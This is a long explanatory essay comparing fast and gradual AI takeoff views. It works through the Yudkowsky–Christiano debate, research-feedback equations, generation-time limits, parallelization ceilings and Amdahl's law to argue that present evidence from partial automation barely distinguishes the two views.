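# AI takeoff claims that present evidence cannot yet test

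## What the fast and gradual views predict, and where they part

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as capable as human experts to AI far more capable than any human. Researchers who expect this transition disagree about its speed. On the fast view, it takes days to months once AI systems do their own research, while on the gradual view it takes years or more. Some who hold the gradual view instead use "gradual" to mean that progress speeds up continuously and visibly changes the world before AI far surpasses people.

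It matters a lot which view is right. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, points out that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons technology, the first country to gain that lead can probably impose its will on everyone else. A takeoff of several years would leave time to study systems slightly weaker than people and for governments to react. But nearly all the evidence comes from the period in which people still do much of the work of AI research, and both views fit that period. They differ about the post-automation period, the time after AI does nearly all AI research work and exceeds the best human researchers.

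### Good's argument

Both views descend from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now usually means a feedback loop that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

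The steps are reasonably sound as far as they go, but they don't specify how long each improvement takes. A machine that needed twenty years to design a slightly better successor would satisfy Good's definition just as well as one that needed an afternoon, and Good doesn't establish whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. He also started from a machine already ahead of everybody, so he left open what the world looks like in the years before. The modern dispute is mostly about these gaps and centres on the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and code of AI, and the better AI then does the same again, with no new chips needed.

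### Yudkowsky's threshold and Christiano's slightly worse AI

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. Hanson expected AI to change the world roughly as farming and industry had, through many small insights and a lot of copying between rivals, with the whole economy growing faster. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead of everyone else.

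On 3 December 2008 Yudkowsky listed the paths that AI might follow and those that he expected it not to follow. He allowed that programmers who only partly understood what they were building might push a system fairly smoothly to the level of an average person. He thought this unlikely, and conceded that it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out the possibility that the programmers would then push the system past the level of a very smart human, and then somewhat past any human, with its progress still smooth. Progress since then has arguably looked more like the path he thought unlikely, with large teams training one system after another, and by his own account this counts somewhat against him. But the path he ruled out involves later systems, which understand their own workings well enough to do AI research better than their makers.

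His reason was a threshold, which he explained using nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom sets off an average of *k* others. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1, sometimes extremely quickly. In Yudkowsky's example of a mass of plutonium, neutron output doubles in a tenth of a second at *k* = 1.0006. He thinks self-improvement behaves the same way. In an online exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he guessed that AI mediocre at improving itself would come a month, or possibly an hour, before AI great at it.

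The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the whole debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, found the comparison confusing because AI has no equivalent of neutron decay. Any system that can keep improving itself is therefore past the threshold in some sense. The important question is whether the second breakthrough takes longer than the first, because the easy ones are gone, or less time, because the system looking for it is now smarter. This seems right, and it replaces the metaphor with a quantity that someone could try to estimate.

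Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradual side of the debate from Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If a system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could undergo one in a month, and it would already have done so. He measured takeoff by world output, which on the gradual view doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

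Yudkowsky mainly replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. He argued that the year before Bitcoin, no currency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and he used human evolution to make the same point. He also doubted that investors would identify the right approach in advance and crowd into it, because the decisive system might be an odd prototype at the edge of a field that is spending billions on other approaches. Christiano granted that such leaps happen where few people are looking, but he expected AI to attract so much money that few easy improvements would remain. They therefore disagree partly about computer science and partly about how well markets find promising approaches.

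Neither side is as certain as its label suggests. Alexander reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In a comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano later raised that to 40–50%, measured by world output, but put almost all of that probability on cases close to the boundary. He gave the more extreme jump less than a 10% chance.

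### Three questions inside the word "fast"

People who argue about whether takeoff will be fast are often answering different questions.

The simplest difference between the two views is how much calendar time takeoff takes. On the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, as reported by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is moderate on this scale. The length of a takeoff also depends on where it is measured from and to. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson gave about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to all of them in under three years. For the tasks in AI research and development alone, his estimate was about 30%. He expects AI research to be automated early,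 so by the time AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it can already do a larger share of AI research, which speeds up the automation of the rest. Both estimates end at full automation, which is roughly where takeoff in the strict sense begins. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he predicted significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats continuity as a separate matter. A jump means that a system appears with no slightly weaker predecessor, but progress without one can still feel like a jump. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper when it goes from 5 to 15, and everything changes when it goes from 66 to 200, though the growth rate is the same. A commenter under *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*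 gives a more technical example. If plain scaling works all the way up, and training takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations for the first transformative AI and 10³⁴ for superintelligence, the two could arrive a year apart even though the path is smooth.

Forecasts also differ on the shape of growth. In exponential growth, the time a quantity takes to double stays constant, while in faster-than-exponential growth this doubling time shrinks. Hanson, at least as Yudkowsky understood him, expected a new exponential with a shorter doubling time than the present economy's. Yudkowsky and Christiano, though prominent opponents in the takeoff debate, both expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

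A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense can be over quickly. In the 2021 exchange he described AI doubling the speed of the entire field of AI research, then doubling it again in six months, and then in three. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long. Five doublings then take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 months, a little over 23 months, and the field ends up working 32 times as fast as it began. The series contains no jump, yet the total never passes 24 months, however many doublings are added. In practice a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process however much the others improve, would presumably interrupt the series somewhere.

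A smooth takeoff might arrive earlier than a sudden one, because people use AI for AI research throughout its development instead of waiting for a finished system. Christiano made a related point in 2018, writing that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected, with some justification, that "sooner" here means sooner relative to superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, measured from the present, than people who expect a fast one.

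### Predictions for three periods

The comparison below is between Yudkowsky's version of the fast view and Christiano's version of the gradual one, and it covers both calendar time and continuity.

| Period | Fast takeoff (Yudkowsky) | Gradual takeoff (Christiano) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI as assistant:** people direct the research and do much of it | Coding assistants and other products get better, steadily or in jumps. The world economy stays near its trend. | Coding assistants get steadily better, and revenue and investment grow with them. The world economy stays near its trend at first. |
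| **AI doing most research work** | Short: perhaps a month, possibly hours. Regulation holds products back, so outsiders see little. | Long enough to watch. The whole field works twice as fast, then four times. AI investment reaches trillions of dollars. |
| **Post-automation period** | AI goes far beyond people in days to months, before the world economy has had time to double. | AI takes about a year to double its impact, then less. Every system has a slightly weaker predecessor already in use. |

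The entries in the first row are almost the same. Yudkowsky's prediction is vaguer, since he said he would have no right to feel very surprised if OpenAI's coding assistant Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, but steadily improving assistants would easily fit both predictions. The entries in the third row are very far apart.

The middle row separates the two views less clearly. When Christiano described trillions of dollars flowing into AI before the end, Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he thought regulators would keep AI from earning that kind of money. He gave the example of a true self-driving car that wins approval a few years after the world has ended. Such a flood of investment would be observable in advance, but it would count more against Yudkowsky's economics than against the fast view itself, since one can drop this belief about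 regulators and keep the threshold.

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent most of a late-night conversation looking for something to bet on, and Christiano eventually said that their real disagreement did not seem to produce many different predictions beforehand. Yudkowsky had already explained that his confident statements were about what happens after AI starts to rise "out of the metaphorical atmosphere". Alexander summarizes the problem as "these worlds look the same until you are dead".

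### The dispute as a conditional

Much of the confusion goes away if we set aside when powerful AI will arrive and ask what happens once it has. Cotra supposes that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will then make in each calendar year.

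On the fast view, physical technology hardly speeds up for some months, because the progress is all in software, where AI improves AI until it is vastly superhuman. After that, technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. In Cotra's account, the gradual view also includes a loop of AI improving AI at a faster-than-exponential rate, but the loop starts only once machines can also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. It therefore builds more gradually, and physical technology begins to speed up before a fully automated scientist exists. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated science would speed progress up only modestly or merely keep it from stalling.

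Cotra chose physical technology because it shows how takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies. If we ask the same question about AI research alone, the two views' answers diverge sooner, because on the fast view software advances first. Fixing the date also keeps arguments about the speed of takeoff separate from arguments about when automation will arrive. The two are easily confused because, as Cotra notes, people who expect a slower takeoff usually expect automation to come later too.

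Testing a conditional claim requires a way to check whether its condition has been met. Cotra proposes one for AI research in another Planned Obsolescence post: AI has fully automated the work if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25%. The post-automation period also requires AI to exceed the best human researchers, which may come a little later. Until some company reaches that point, the "if" half of the conditional is unmet, and observations can bear on the other half only indirectly.

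### What counts as a test

How much an observation bears on the dispute depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one view than under the other:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, given fast takeoff) ÷ P(observation, given gradual takeoff)

The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Good also did much to develop this way of weighing evidence, according to You On AI's *I. J. Good*.

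Christiano gives a fast takeoff one chance in three, or odds of 1 to 2. The other probabilities in this example are invented. If an observation has a 90% chance of occurring under the fast view and an 80% chance under the gradual view, the ratio of the two is 1.125, and seeing it raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 33% to 36%. If another observation has a 50% chance under the fast view and a 5% chance under the gradual view, the ratio is 10, and seeing it raises the probability from 33% to 83%. The second observation is less likely under both views but far more informative. A test of one view against the other means an observation whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

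Coding assistants that improve every year fit both the fast and the gradual view, so they do little to test either. If anything, they favour Christiano slightly, because he committed himself to steady improvement while Yudkowsky allowed for almost anything, as Christiano argued in 2021. How much they favour him depends on the version of the fast view. In the version Cotra describes, AI's cognitive abilities grow rapidly but smoothly the whole way through, so steady improvement is almost no evidence against it.

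Some months after their conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on a bet, about whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky thought this only a little more likely than Christiano did. Their estimates were so close that neither result could change anyone's view of takeoff much. Alexander also admitted that he had not worked out how the question connected to takeoff.

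Hanson raised the underlying difficulty in 2008, arguing that new theories are easy to invent, so people should check them "near", where they know a lot, before applying them "far", where they know little. Yudkowsky agreed that this is good practice where possible, but doubted that it always is. Both have a point, because checking a theory of AI progress against the present can support its claims about the post-automation period, but only if rival theories would have predicted the present wrongly. Ten independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each would combine to a useful ratio of about 3.2. But ten successive points on one trend line are not independent, and anyone who already expected the trend to continue learns very little from the tenth.

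## The equations of the feedback loop

Alexander's question, whether the second breakthrough takes longer to find than the first, has a standard mathematical form. Economists developed it for ordinary technologies, where companies keep hiring researchers while the remaining ideas get harder to find. Most recent models of takeoff borrow their equation and change only the source of the researchers.

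### More researchers, harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the original model in 1995. In the version for AI, A stands for software quality and E for effective research labour, meaning the amount of research work that people and AI do together, counted in human researchers. Software quality then rises at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A turns this into a percentage growth rate, which is easier to read:

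growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower figure, because people working at the same time duplicate results and get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve.

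A research staff of fixed size improves software more and more slowly. If β = 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the second takes 9 months and the third 18. Real industries avoid this slowdown by hiring. When the workforce grows steadily, software quality eventually doubles r times for each doubling of the workforce, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. At r = 1.5, if the workforce doubles every year, software quality doubles three times every two years. Researchers can therefore estimate r from history by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast its research workforce grew.

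### What full automation changes

People now do much of the research, so E depends heavily on hiring. After full automation, it depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run and how good they are. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats E as proportional to A and considers two kinds of software progress. The first reduces the computing needed to run a system. If that computing halves, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles when A does. The second reduces the computing needed for training, which gives a more capable system rather than more copies. To keep E proportional to A in this case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in step with the capability gains, an assumption they admit is potentially questionable.

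Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

As software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, meaning that r (λ divided by β) is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argued that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

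Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose that β = 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months:

| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Third | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 8.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 10.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| **All five** | **35.6 months** | **22.5 months** | **12.6 months** |

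After five doublings, software is 32 times as good as it was at the start. Five more doublings would bring the total time to about 15 months at r = 1.5 and to more than 11 years at r = 0.7.

Early growth changes little as r crosses the threshold of 1. The first five doublings take about 24 months with r = 0.95 and about 21 months with r = 1.05. Although growth eventually fades in the first case and runs away in the second, an outside observer would struggle to tell them apart at this stage.

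The weakest part of the derivation is probably the unit in which E counts researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that if enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper, which is hard to believe. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Chan and colleagues raise the same worry and note that it could favour faster progress, because if many mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, an AI that becomes a genius adds more than the proportional rule allows. But it also means that running more copies achieves little when capability has stalled.

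It also follows that A has no fixed relationship to ability. The equation gives the time for each doubling of software quality, but not the number of doublings between a system as good as human experts and one far beyond them. Two people could agree on r and still disagree about the length of takeoff because one thinks the gap is five doublings and the other thinks it is twenty.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) restate the condition in a way that doesn't require full automation or a constant r. They ask by what percentage the speed of improvement, dA/dt, rises when A rises by 1%, counting every route by which better software helps to produce more of it. Progress feeds on itself if the answer is above 1%. In the fully automated model the answer is (1 − β) + λ percent, so the two conditions agree. Good treated full automation as enough,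 but progress still doesn't feed on itself if β outweighs λ. They roughly estimate that the loop today has about three-fifths of the strength it needs to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger. Both views of takeoff are compatible with that estimate at this stage.

### Tenfold in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used the model to estimate how quickly AI progress could speed up. They took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of historical estimates for three subfields of AI research and make r about 1.39. The difference λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or roughly 8.5, doublings. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is about how long software progress now takes to halve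 the computing needed to train a system of given ability. Rounding up to nine doublings, they get

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on assumptions, most of which Chan and colleagues state: AI does all the research from the first day, E stays proportional to A, and neither chips nor data run short. The exponents also have to hold while software becomes several hundred times better, but the data behind them come from a period when computing was also growing rapidly.

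With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. But λ is supposed to capture duplicated work, which should keep it at or below 1. If both exponents are too high by the same factor, that error doesn't affect their ratio r or whether it passes the threshold. It does affect the speed, so an estimate of r alone can't be used to predict when anything will happen. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months and requires software to become more than 100,000 times better along the way.

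Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, with these numbers, the equation makes software quality infinite after 19.0 months, or after 16.65 months if 4.5 months describes the initial growth rate instead of the time the first doubling takes. Chan and colleagues regard infinite progress as impossible, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The headline result of 17 months therefore falls about two months before the 19.0-month point, at which the model certainly fails. Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random times, and found that the threshold stays at r = 1 but a spread of dates replaces the single date.

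An equation of this kind can fit past data very well and still fail to predict what comes next. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 three scientists fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast, after accelerating for most of recorded history. The curve's fit was good evidence for it in 1960 but gave no warning of the slowdown.

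The 17 months might be too long because the calculation assumes that progress starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces, in a day. A model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so expert-level AI at present running costs would amount to some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. If the workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, progress under the equation with λ = 1.40 would be almost 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take about twelve minutes. Starting from today's pace avoids this result, which nobody believes, but it also leaves out whatever jump does occur.

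If full automation immediately made research ten times as fast, every figure in the table above would shrink to a tenth. Five doublings would take under four months even with r = 0.7, so takeoff could be fast even if progress was slowing down the whole time.

### Generation time

In the equation, every improvement contributes to research as soon as it is found. In practice, people or AIs must first build the improved system, train it, test it and put it to work. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one turn of this loop the generation time and shows that it changes how the model can behave. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the delay is already a problem by the third doubling, which takes about 2.6 months, because a large training run can take three months or more.

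Ord argues that if each turn of the loop takes at least some minimum time, however small, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn improves AI by a finite amount, so software quality is finite on every date, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. For it to become infinite in a finite time, the time per turn has to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many turns fit into that time.

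If each turn of the loop takes half as long as the one before, like the doublings in Christiano's scenario, infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. This isn't true if the nth turn takes 6/n months, so that the turns last 6 months, then 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. The turns still shrink towards zero, but a thousand of them take about 45 months, a million take about 86, and the total has no upper limit. Capability therefore doesn't become infinite in a finite time, even if every system improves on the last by an enormous factor.

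The only other requirement is that software quality eventually rises past every level, even if the improvements get smaller and smaller. This is surprising because informal arguments about takeoff mostly concern how large each improvement will be, while in Ord's analysis a finite-time explosion depends almost entirely on how soon each one arrives.

Growth faster than exponential is much easier to get than growth that reaches infinity by a finite date. The percentage gain from each turn of the loop only has to keep rising, even if every turn takes the same time. Ord gives the example of AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Continued indefinitely, this pattern eventually exceeds every exponential but never reaches infinity. Li and colleagues found the same when they added a fixed delay before better AI could contribute to research. With r above 1,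 the delay removes the explosion date, but growth is still extremely fast because, in the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by r during each delay.

Almost nobody expected takeoff to reach infinity, but a minimum generation time also limits its practical speed. The doubling time of software quality equals the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation. At ten times today's pace, software quality doubles about every two weeks. To sustain that pace, each new system would have to be about 100 times better than the one that built it if a generation takes three months, but only a little over 40% better if a generation takes one week.

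Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison depends on the same quantity. At *k* = 1.0006, doubling takes more than a thousand generations, and the reaction is violent only because those generations fit into a tenth of a second. An AI research loop with the same *k* and one-month generations would take almost a century to double.

Ord's examples of possible loops range in length from decades for a successor to the present method of printing chips, through months for a better way of training models from scratch, to seconds for rewriting the software scaffolding around a model. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Chan and colleagues mention ways that might avoid long training runs, such as repeatedly improving an existing model or making training more efficient, but they don't know how far these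 can go. I think Ord is right that some minimum loop length will remain. The two views differ on whether that minimum is a quarter of a year or a week, and his mathematics can't show which is right.

### From human speed to a plateau

Ord considers one path especially plausible, in which the generation time falls to a floor and each generation improves on the last by about the same percentage. At first, people do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time shrinks and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, improvements run out and capability levels off.

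On this path, progress accelerates because fast machine steps replace slow human ones, and the acceleration ends when no slow steps remain. Someone extrapolating from the middle of the acceleration would predict an explosion to infinity. During the later machine-speed phase, an observer would measure a constant growth rate and might conclude that no explosion had taken place, even though AI could by then be making years of progress every month.

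The level at which AI stops improving is a separate question from how fast it gets there. Ord lists several limits that could stop it. Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Lower limits include the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, and the gaps in the available training data. The process might stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. A takeoff could therefore be very fast and end only modestly above the best people, whereas Good's argument, and much that followed, tends to assume that AI stops improving only at the limits of intelligence itself.

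A ceiling also slows progress before AI reaches it. In the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the returns to software research worsen as software approaches its effective limits. Chan and colleagues likewise accept that r must eventually fall below 1, and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible first. Their calculation works only if r does not fall below 1 until software is several hundred times better than at the start.

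Ord concludes that measurements over any limited stretch of a process can neither confirm nor rule out that it reaches infinity, unless one assumes a particular form for the equation, because the answer depends on the process's entire future course. High returns now are some evidence of high returns later, but they don't settle the question. His argument concerns growth that is strictly infinite, but the practical version of the problem seems just as serious, since a floor or a ceiling may not show up in the data until AI gets near it.

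### Linked loops

Besides improving software, AI could design better chips, and the wealth it creates could pay for more research of every kind. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these connections as a network in which progress in one field of research raises productivity in the others. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop does so alone.

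Suppose, as a simplification, that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that effective research labour in each field equals software quality times chip quality. The two values of r then add together, and growth accelerates if the sum is above 1. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.4 for chips, growth would fade in either field alone but accelerate in the two together, because the sum is 1.1.

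Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, growth reaches infinity within six years when software research is fully automated and AI does just 5% of the work in other sectors. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. Ord's point about generation time presumably applies here too, since the infinity again comes from a growth equation, but the finding that weak loops can reinforce one another doesn't depend on growth reaching infinity.

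This result makes some kind of acceleration more likely, but it does less to raise the likelihood of a takeoff lasting days or months. New software can go back into research almost at once, while new chips require factories that take years to build. If the explosion needs chips, its generation time is long and its course looks more like Cotra's description of the gradual view. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the slower loops a higher chance of sustaining acceleration by themselves, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

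### The limits of adding researchers

The twelve-minute doubling showed that the standard model goes wrong when the workforce grows enormously. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, explains why and proposes a fix in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell imagines trying to double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. But in the standard model, enough engineers could always do it.

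AI research has similar limits. In many experiments, computations have to wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment faster. A million AI researchers would also need enough useful work to do and a way to learn from one another's results. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research labour a project can use at one time. Better tools raise the ceiling, as when a company learns to coordinate larger teams of AI agents, but raising it also takes research.

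The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas, an explosion happens later. If it only just keeps pace with that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

This illustration uses Chan and colleagues' exponents and assumes that the ceiling limits research from the start. If each doubling of software quality also doubles the number of researchers that a project can use, the pace of progress still rises tenfold in about 17 months. If each doubling raises that number by 80%, the same speed-up takes almost three years. Below about 65%, progress doesn't accelerate at all. The difference between 100% and 65% isn't large, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how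 much that number rises with each doubling.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Copies of one AI can share code and results without years of training, so switching from people to machines might raise the ceiling a lot in one step. AI researchers could also become individually smarter, which helps even when adding more of them doesn't. But copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

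### What each view has to assume

Whether r is above 1 does not distinguish the fast view from the gradual one. Christiano expects doubling times to keep shrinking, so his gradual view also requires r above 1. For Yudkowsky's fast view, r above 1 is not enough, because if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, takeoff cannot finish in days however high r is.

AI can go from expert-level to vastly superhuman in days or weeks only if research becomes many times faster almost as soon as AI takes it over. Each generation must then take only days or bring an enormous gain, and the project must be able to use its new researchers productively. The ceiling on AI ability must also be far above human level. A high r helps, but a large enough initial jump could partly replace it. These requirements are weaker for a takeoff of several months, but the first few generations must still be short or unusually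 productive.

The gradual view holds if any one of these conditions fails by a wide margin. That would happen if each generation still took several months and didn't bring a huge leap, if useful parallel work had a low limit, or if the software loop faded and acceleration then depended on chips. Christiano's argument about slightly worse AI is another reason to expect no large jump at full automation.

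This asymmetry somewhat favours the gradual view, but the conditions are not independent, so their probabilities should not simply be multiplied together. An AI much better at research than any person would also look for ways to shorten training and coordinate its copies, so meeting one condition would make the others more likely.

Of these quantities, only r has a historical record, and that record comes from human researchers working while the supply of chips grew quickly. Companies also know how long their present systems take to build, so Ord suggests that governments require them to report it. But today's generation time is only an upper bound on the eventual floor. No one has directly measured the size of the initial jump, the limit on useful parallel work among millions of AI researchers, or the height of the ceiling, because the conditions that would reveal them haven't yet occurred.

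## Why partial automation fits both views

AI already does a good deal of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI at Anthropic, a leading AI company, worked with only general human supervision on 26% of research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But the speedup at 26% may not show how much faster research would go at 100%.

The argument that this won't work has four premises:

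1. While people still do part of the research, their part largely sets the overall pace.
2. The tasks that AI has taken over are a poor guide to the tasks that it hasn't.
3. Full automation would bring far more research labour than anyone has seen at work on one problem.
4. Research will reorganise itself around what AI does well, so today's division of tasks won't last.

If all four premises hold, most observations from the partly automated period are about equally probable on either view of takeoff. Only the premise about pace follows almost entirely from arithmetic, and even that premise needs a qualification.

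### The unautomated remainder

Suppose that AI does a share f of the work k times faster, where f counts the time the work used to take, and that everything else goes at the old pace. A project that once took a year now takes (1 − f) + f/k years, so

total speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to programs that can run only partly in parallel. Total speed never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large k becomes.

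| Share of work automated (f) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In a crude version of the dispute, automated research is 1,000 times as fast as human research on the fast view and 10 times as fast on the gradual view. If AI does half the work, research as a whole becomes 2.0 times as fast on the fast view and 1.8 times as fast on the gradual view. If AI does 99% of the work, those figures rise to 91 and 9.

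No one can measure research speed precisely enough to tell the two views apart when 50% of the work is automated. If measurements typically err by about 0.5, an observed speed of 2.0 favors a fast takeoff by a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.07, which would move Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff to about 35%. Uncertainty about f, the share of work automated, makes the views even harder to distinguish, because a company that has automated 50% of its work with k at 100 speeds up by the same factor, 1.98, as a company that has automated 55% with k at 10.

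Slow progress at this stage is therefore also poor evidence for the gradual view. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation. Even perfect AI would then give a speed-up of only about 1.4 times, so the paper concludes that a tenfold speed-up is out of the question. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the share staying at 30%.

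There is evidence that research has bottlenecks of this sort. The economist Benjamin Jones points out that a computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field combines its inputs roughly as Amdahl's law describes. Those estimates are based on differences between people on research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about machines.

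### The tasks that come last

Companies give AI the tasks it does well and measure k on those tasks. The remaining tasks are probably not a random sample of the original ones.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange the work as a ladder in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Software and hardware engineering is at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs, and they warned that much of the data about those rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. This seems sensible, but it assumes the rungs are roughly evenly spaced.

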